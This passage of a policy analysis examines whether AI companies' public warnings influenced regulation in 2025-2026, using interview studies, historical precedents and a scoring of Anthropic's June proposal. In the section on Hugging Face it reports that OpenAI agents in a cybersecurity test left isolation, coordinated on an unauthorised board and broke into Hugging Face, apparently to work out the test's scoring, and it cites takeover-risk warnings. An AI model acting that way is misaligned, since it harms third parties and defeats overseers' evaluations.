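| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publicising only favourable ones |
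| Status | 7 | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through news coverage |

Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, long before the large campaign spending of 2026.

Public warnings belong to the leading channel of influence. One expert said that voluntary practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The transparency laws of 2025 and 2026 partly support this, since they require safety frameworks, which a few companies had already published. Wei and colleagues add that such influence is not always harmful.

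Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars anyway. This counts somewhat against the theory that developers ask for regulation to keep out small rivals. Most of the experts also thought American policy had not yet been captured.

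The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people from civil society groups or their funders, and none were with employees of general-purpose AI developers. The interviews also took place before legislators had voted on any of the main state laws.

In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 examples of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument for leaving companies alone was that regulation stifles innovation. But the results depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they had collected themselves and in only 3% of the 75 taken from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21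 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. The researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

Written comments to government are easier to study, because American agencies must usually publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information related to AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Earlier researchers, by contrast, had warned that well-resourced groups could gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited far more legal and government sources than the businesses did, so companies may leave that work to them.

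This evidence covers what officials received, but not what they did with it. A company with private access to a minister also may not bother to write a well-referenced comment. Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, it had not changed the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect its rule in court, so even a citation is weak evidence of influence.

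Other researchers have studied who takes part and what they say:

- *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations in three countries. In Australia, firms and trade associations sent about 30% of the responses and individuals 36%.
- *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) examines how well language models can measure the positions in 857 submissions to EU consultations on AI. The last of these submissions arrived in April 2021, so they cannot show the effect of warnings made since 2023.
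- *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the themes of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024. The ideas that recur at a hearing may never reach a statute, and these hearings led to no federal law.

Meeting records also suggest that industry has a great deal of access to policymakers. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Corporate Europe Observatory that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission officials in 2023 were with industry. But the AI Act, agreed in December 2023, still put duties on developers that several of them had opposed.

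None of this research measures how much a developer's warning changed a law. To measure that, researchers would have to trace companies' requests through the drafts of many bills and also examine bills on which the companies said nothing. The comparison of Anthropic's 2024 letter with SB 1047 does part of this for one bill. Nobody appears to have done it for AI legislation as a whole, and private meetings and unpublished drafts would leave gaps in any attempt.

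### Four earlier requests for regulation

Biologists asked for rules on their own work decades before AI developers did. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists to postpone some experiments and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories contained them safely. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. It needed no new law because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw its grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have bound them, but many biologists lobbied against the bills and none passed. Biologists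 had asked for rules but resisted stricter ones from legislators, much as several AI companies did over SB 1047.

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and DuPont spent much of the next decade disputing the evidence and opposing controls. In September 1986 it announced that it would support international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which went further than DuPont had asked by requiring countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

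DuPont knew of possible substitutes, but they were more expensive and would take years to bring to market, so it had little reason to invest in them unless regulation created demand. It also preferred a treaty to an American law that would not have applied to foreign producers. The announcement probably made it easier for the American government to push for strong controls, but DuPont was adapting to a change that had already begun. Governments had signed a general agreement on the ozone layer in 1985, and British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica the same year.

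In July 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for laws on facial recognition, and that December he set out what they should contain. In March 2020 Washington, Microsoft's home state, enacted a law sponsored by Senator Joe Nguyen, who worked for Microsoft. It requires public agencies to publish reports on their use of the technology, train their staff and, in most cases, get a warrant before using it for continuous surveillance. Companies that sell it to agencies must let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. The law did not include the rules Smith had wanted for private businesses that use facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium instead. Washington's law was much better for companies that sold facial recognition, such as Microsoft, than a ban like the one San Francisco had already imposed on its own agencies.

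In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg used a Washington Post op-ed to ask for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move data between services. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on any of these subjects, although a narrow 2025 law requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent. The closest attempt was a privacy bill that a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. It never reached a vote of the full House, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same dispute over whether federal law should override state law.

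| | Asilomar | CFCs | Facial recognition | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | NIH guidelines for risky experiments | International limits | Rules for government and business use | Rules on four subjects |
| Result | Guidelines for NIH-funded research | A treaty stricter than the request | A state law, mainly for public agencies | No comprehensive federal law |
| Time taken | 16 months from the conference, 23 from the letter | 12 months to signature, 27 to entry into force | 20 months | More than seven years without one |
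| Ready substitute | Yes, in effect: safer laboratories and weakened bacteria | Partly: known chemicals, not yet on the market | None needed, since Microsoft could keep selling | None for advertising based on personal data |
| Specific text | Yes, a detailed conference statement | No, but negotiators were drafting one | Yes, from December 2018 | No |
| Willing authority | Yes, a funding agency | Yes, the American government and several others | Yes, the state legislature | No, Congress was divided |
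| United insiders | Mostly | In the US, but European producers resisted strict cuts | Largely: Amazon also asked for a law | No |

The three requests that led to rules went to authorities willing to act, and Facebook's did not. This is a limited explanation, because the best evidence that an authority was willing is that it acted. How much a rule would restrict those requesting it may explain more. The NIH guidelines let most research continue, and Washington's law left Microsoft free to sell its product. The transparency laws of 2025 and 2026 are similar, since they mostly require what careful developers already did.

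The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for measures that would cost developers more money, such as a limit on the pace of AI development. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, but a developer that agrees to slow down has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. It might lose less if all its rivals slowed down too. The governments that negotiated the Protocol could also measure CFC production fairly easily, whereas nobody has yet built a reliable way to check how fast a rival is training its models.

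The three successes among these four cases do not show how often insiders who ask for rules get them. People remember Asilomar and Montreal because rules followed, while many requests that led nowhere have been forgotten. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by asking lobbyists about their most recent issue, and most of those issues ended with no change in policy. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions that often occur together.

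## Did the warnings cause the policy changes, or did incidents, voters and campaigners?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Frontier AI had few such events before 2026 but several that year, so a government that acted on AI that year may have been responding to a break-in, a resignation or angry voters rather than to a company's warning.

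### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace. At first it gave access only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) says the Trump administration had taken a more hands-off approach to AI until then. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* adds that the White House was already working on AI security and that Mythos sped up that work. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, led the work. She and other officials discussed the model with Amodei at a meeting on 17 April.

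Officials saw Mythos as both a threat and a tool. They were frustrated that developers had not consulted them before building it or OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a rival model announced in May, according to National Law Review's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026). Federal agencies also wanted to use Mythos, but complained that the White House had not told them how (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). By 11 June officials were considering whether the federal cybersecurity agency should scan government networks with it (Kelley, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026).

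The next day the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government used export controls and cited national security. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign users, according to *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Fudan University, 2026), but the company disabled both models for everyone, which began the suspension of nearly three weeks. The order came two days after Amodei asked for a government power to block models, but nothing on record connects the two.

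### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers.

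A Los Angeles Times columnist complained in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that people were largely treating the attack as "a giant oopsie we can learn from". Congress later took it more seriously, with Senator Hawley's investigation and several bills that Crowell & Moring connect to the summer's breaches, including the two that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the standards agency, write security standards for organisations that use agents. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed that developers promptly report any loss of control over an agent.

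The bills on lawsuits are the best evidence that the attack itself changed what legislators proposed. They fit the event closely, and none of the developers' main proposals had included a new right to sue.

The FRONTIER Act is a less clear case. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), although Crowell & Moring date it to June. Its audits and incident reports had already appeared in the draft of 4 June, five weeks before the attack, although the bill looks like a response because he introduced it in the week OpenAI's role became public. In his statement, Obernolte said that regulation must keep pace with AI and mentioned neither the attack nor any company. He also needed less persuading than most legislators, because he has a graduate degree in AI and had been trying for years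 to write a federal framework.

### Resignations, scientists and campaigners

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September seems to have alarmed Congress more than any company statement that month. He spoke as a critic of the companies, but people listened partly because he had worked at one. Staff also influenced what the companies said. Employees published their open letter on pacing in July, two months before Amodei's essay on the subject.

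In November Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, and was head of safety at the federal testing centre, CAISI, until 2026. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could not stop them. He thought the chance was about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that any such figure was subjective, because no model or comparable set of past events could produce one.

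Christiano is only partly independent, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices. But he spoke for himself, and following his advice that developers should probably slow down now would be costly for OpenAI. The lectures came too late to influence any law, order or accord adopted by October. His earlier work inside government may have mattered more, though it left much less public evidence.

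Campaign groups often supply the details of legislation. Fathom (2026), a non-profit, says it developed and championed independent verification for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, which uses this idea, the government would license competing private verifiers and could exclude any whose work proved poor. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had asked for a similarly early power in its framework in June. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called in November for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt dangerous models.

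### Voters and data centres

In an NBC exit poll in November, 23% of voters said an AI-related issue was "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Crowell & Moring say it was about AI and data centres together. If it covered both, a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about extinction could have given the same answer.

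Other polls suggest that the first kind of voter was more common. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, reports their August poll of a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. In that poll, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

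Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show that data centres decided the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. Most voters in the poll also thought AI did more harm than good.

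Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a tally in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers' counts differed. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". Before the election he promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he lost.

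Politicians responded most clearly on electricity costs, the subject voters cared about most. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The FRONTIER Act had no comparable vote that month, and Trahan was still rewriting it. Public anger may help a frontier safety law in 2027, but mainly by making legislators less afraid of the industry, since few voters were asking for audits of model developers.

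### Why incidents and warnings are hard to separate

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview alarmed Washington, although the model had not caused a disaster. The announcement was therefore both the incident and the warning. Anthropic chose when to announce the model, how to describe it and who could use it. Amodei then cited the model in June as proof that AI needed binding rules.

The attack on Hugging Face was different because the victim disclosed it first, and would have had reason to do so regardless of OpenAI's views on regulation. But OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers and let outside researchers study them. Otherwise, Congress might have known about the break-in but learned little about its cause. Companies therefore strengthen the case for regulation when they disclose incidents and weaken it when they hide them, even if they take no public position on the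 law.

An incident's effect on policy also depends on how people interpret it. METR's account of agents trying to understand a scoring system could support better isolation of tests. Christiano thought the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Amodei used the attack to argue for slower development. Earlier warnings may have made the more alarming interpretations easier to believe. Altman had told senators in 2023 that models should be tested for the ability to escape, so legislators had already heard of the danger when agents got out of a test three years later. Comparing dates would not detect this kind of influence.

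Wording can also mislead about who influenced a law. Anthropic's June framework would let Congress override state law only on functions it "has expressly chosen to occupy", such as catastrophic-risk testing, evaluator licensing and closely related reporting. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the same phrase and a nearly identical list. The two probably share a source, or one copied the other. If the phrase appeared in a statute, a researcher could credit either the company or the campaigners.

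### Three outcomes

Process tracing can still narrow the possibilities. The table compares SB 53, the June order and the September accord on whether a warning came first, whether decision-makers cited it, whether the text borrowed from it, and whether the outcome was likely without it. Researchers call the first a hoop test, because a warning that came too late cannot be the cause, though coming early is only weak evidence that it was. Distinctive wording borrowed from a warning is stronger evidence, closer to what they call a smoking gun. Whether the outcome was likely without the warning is always a matter of judgement.

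| | SB 53 | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a warning come first? | Yes, but SB 1047 came before Anthropic's call for transparency laws | Yes, though mainly a claim about danger | Yes, but so did the attack on Hugging Face |
| Did decision-makers cite it? | Wiener credited the governor's experts | Not in the order, though officials often cited Mythos | Not in the accord |
| Did the text borrow from it? | Partly, from Anthropic's 2024 letter | Perhaps, from how Anthropic released Mythos | Little that was distinctive |
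| Was the outcome likely without it? | Some law probably was, perhaps in another form | Yes, though probably later | Probably, given the incidents |

Incidents explain California's SB 53 least well. Newsom signed it in September 2025, more than six months before Anthropic unveiled Mythos and more than nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its supporters had to take seriously a kind of catastrophe that had not happened, and warnings from companies and scientists are an obvious reason they did. The 2023 extinction statement, signed by both executives and independent researchers, had made the subject respectable.

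Campaigners then acted on the concern by sponsoring SB 1047 and SB 53. They and Wiener would probably have pursued a law even if Anthropic had not asked for one. Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the mildness of SB 53, since the company had asked that developers be allowed to write their own safety protocols. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his experts' report also pushed towards a milder law.

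The details of the White House's June order fit the alarm about Mythos, although the order names no company or model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The order put the Treasury Secretary in charge of forming the clearinghouse for software flaws, which makes sense if banks were among those most worried. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. Its plan to let "trusted partners" use a model early resembles what Anthropic was already doing with Mythos. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reports that policymakers and security officials had increasingly cited Mythos as evidence of a changing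 threat.

The companies then helped to write a mild response. Gold reports that major AI companies, including Anthropic, worked directly with the White House on the order, and that many wanted a shorter review than the 90 days in an earlier draft. David Sacks, by then a former adviser, reportedly raised objections with Trump in person. The final limit was 30 days. Accounts differ on when the order changed. MeriTalk calls it narrower than the version Trump shelved in May, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the result, but a company gives up little by praising a voluntary scheme.

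Anthropic's announcement therefore helped determine when the order was issued, and probably its focus on cyberattacks. There is no similar evidence that officials acted because a company had told them the law was lagging. Some kind of order would probably have been issued even without Anthropic's announcement, since OpenAI announced a comparable model in May and the White House was already working on the subject.

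**The September accord.** Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, so the essay did not quickly persuade him. In the next two weeks, OpenAI had another incident and paused training again. Many members of Congress were calling for action, and Trump's party was allied with an unpopular industry five weeks before an election. Any of these could have made an accord more attractive, and no public record shows which did.

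The text, especially its clause on hacking, suggests that the incidents had more influence than the warnings. It includes an outside evaluator, as Amodei's essay did, but that idea could also have come from the June House draft or the July Illinois law.

The accord consists of the companies' promises, so it still needed their consent. Amodei and Altman had already pledged more than it requires, so they had no reason to refuse. Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, but the accord does not require one, so he could sign too. Biden had also obtained voluntary promises in 2023, without an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Presidents can get such promises fairly easily, so the accord can be explained without Amodei's essay.

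### Scoring Anthropic's June proposal

Preference attainment asks how much of what an actor wanted it got. Anthropic's June framework has enough detail for a worked example. The table divides its duties for developers, and the powers to enforce them, into 13 elements. Each gets the highest score it had reached in federal policy by 1 December 2026:

- enacted, if a federal rule required it;
- voluntary, if companies had promised it to the federal government since June;
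- introduced, if it was only in a bill or published draft;
- absent, if it was in none of these.

State laws and companies' own policies do not count. Information about the bill's contents comes from summaries by Crowell & Moring, Fathom and the bill's sponsors, and from *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

| Element of the framework | Score | Closest federal measure |
|---|---|---|
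| Test models for the four catastrophic risks | Voluntary | The accord's controls, which do not mention automated research |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Introduced | FRONTIER Act |
| Certify compliance every year | Absent | None |
| Publish a system card, describing a model's tests and risks | Introduced | FRONTIER Act |
| Publish a risk report every six months | Introduced | FRONTIER Act's ongoing assessments, a loose match |
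| Report serious incidents to government | Introduced | FRONTIER Act |
| Have an independent evaluator review the risks | Voluntary | The accord's outside auditor, who need not publish anything |
| Set standards or licences for evaluators | Introduced | FRONTIER Act |
| Protect model weights and training systems from theft | Absent | None |
| Hire people to attack the developer's own defences, and report the results | Absent | None |
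| Fine developers that break the rules | Introduced | The House draft of 4 June |
| Protect whistleblowers | Introduced | A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, from May 2025 |
| Let government block dangerous models | Introduced | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |

Of the 13 elements, none had been enacted, 2 had been adopted voluntarily, 8 had been introduced in bills or drafts, and 3 were absent. Anthropic therefore got none of the 13 if only binding rules count as success, 2 (15%) if voluntary measures count too, and 10 (77%) if bills and drafts are also included. The eight elements in bills and drafts had not yet changed what a developer must do.

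Some of the scores are debatable. One could score the last element as enacted, because the government blocked Anthropic's models in June and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". That would give 1 of 13, or 3 with voluntary measures. But Anthropic had asked for a power with defined grounds, equal treatment of developers and a quick route to court, and unspecified criteria are nearly the opposite of that. The scoring also gives the power to block a model the same weight as a yearly certificate, though the power would matter far more.

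At least six of the ten elements that made some progress were already in a bill or published draft before Anthropic released its framework on 10 June, so even a perfect score would not show that Anthropic caused anything. Grassley's bill had covered whistleblowers a year earlier. The House draft of 4 June included safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, licensed auditors and fines. Tech Times reports that the draft also had the same 15-day deadline for incidents and $500 million revenue threshold as Anthropic's framework. Both numbers were in California's SB 53, so Anthropic and the House sponsors probably drew on that law.

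A developer can also appear to succeed when lawmakers do nothing. Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed a strict federal law. Congress passed no law overriding them, so adding this request to the table would raise Anthropic's score without any evidence that its lobbying had worked.

If the warnings influenced policy, the power to block models is the most likely example. The announcement that accompanied Amodei's June essay said this power would go beyond "existing proposals in Congress", and accounts of the 4 June draft do not mention one. Six weeks later, the FRONTIER Act included an emergency version. But in those six weeks the government had used export controls to stop Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan had also invited public comments on their draft, and Fathom thanked them for making improvements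 suggested "from across the field". Those comments could show whether Anthropic asked the sponsors for the power, and whether someone else had asked first.
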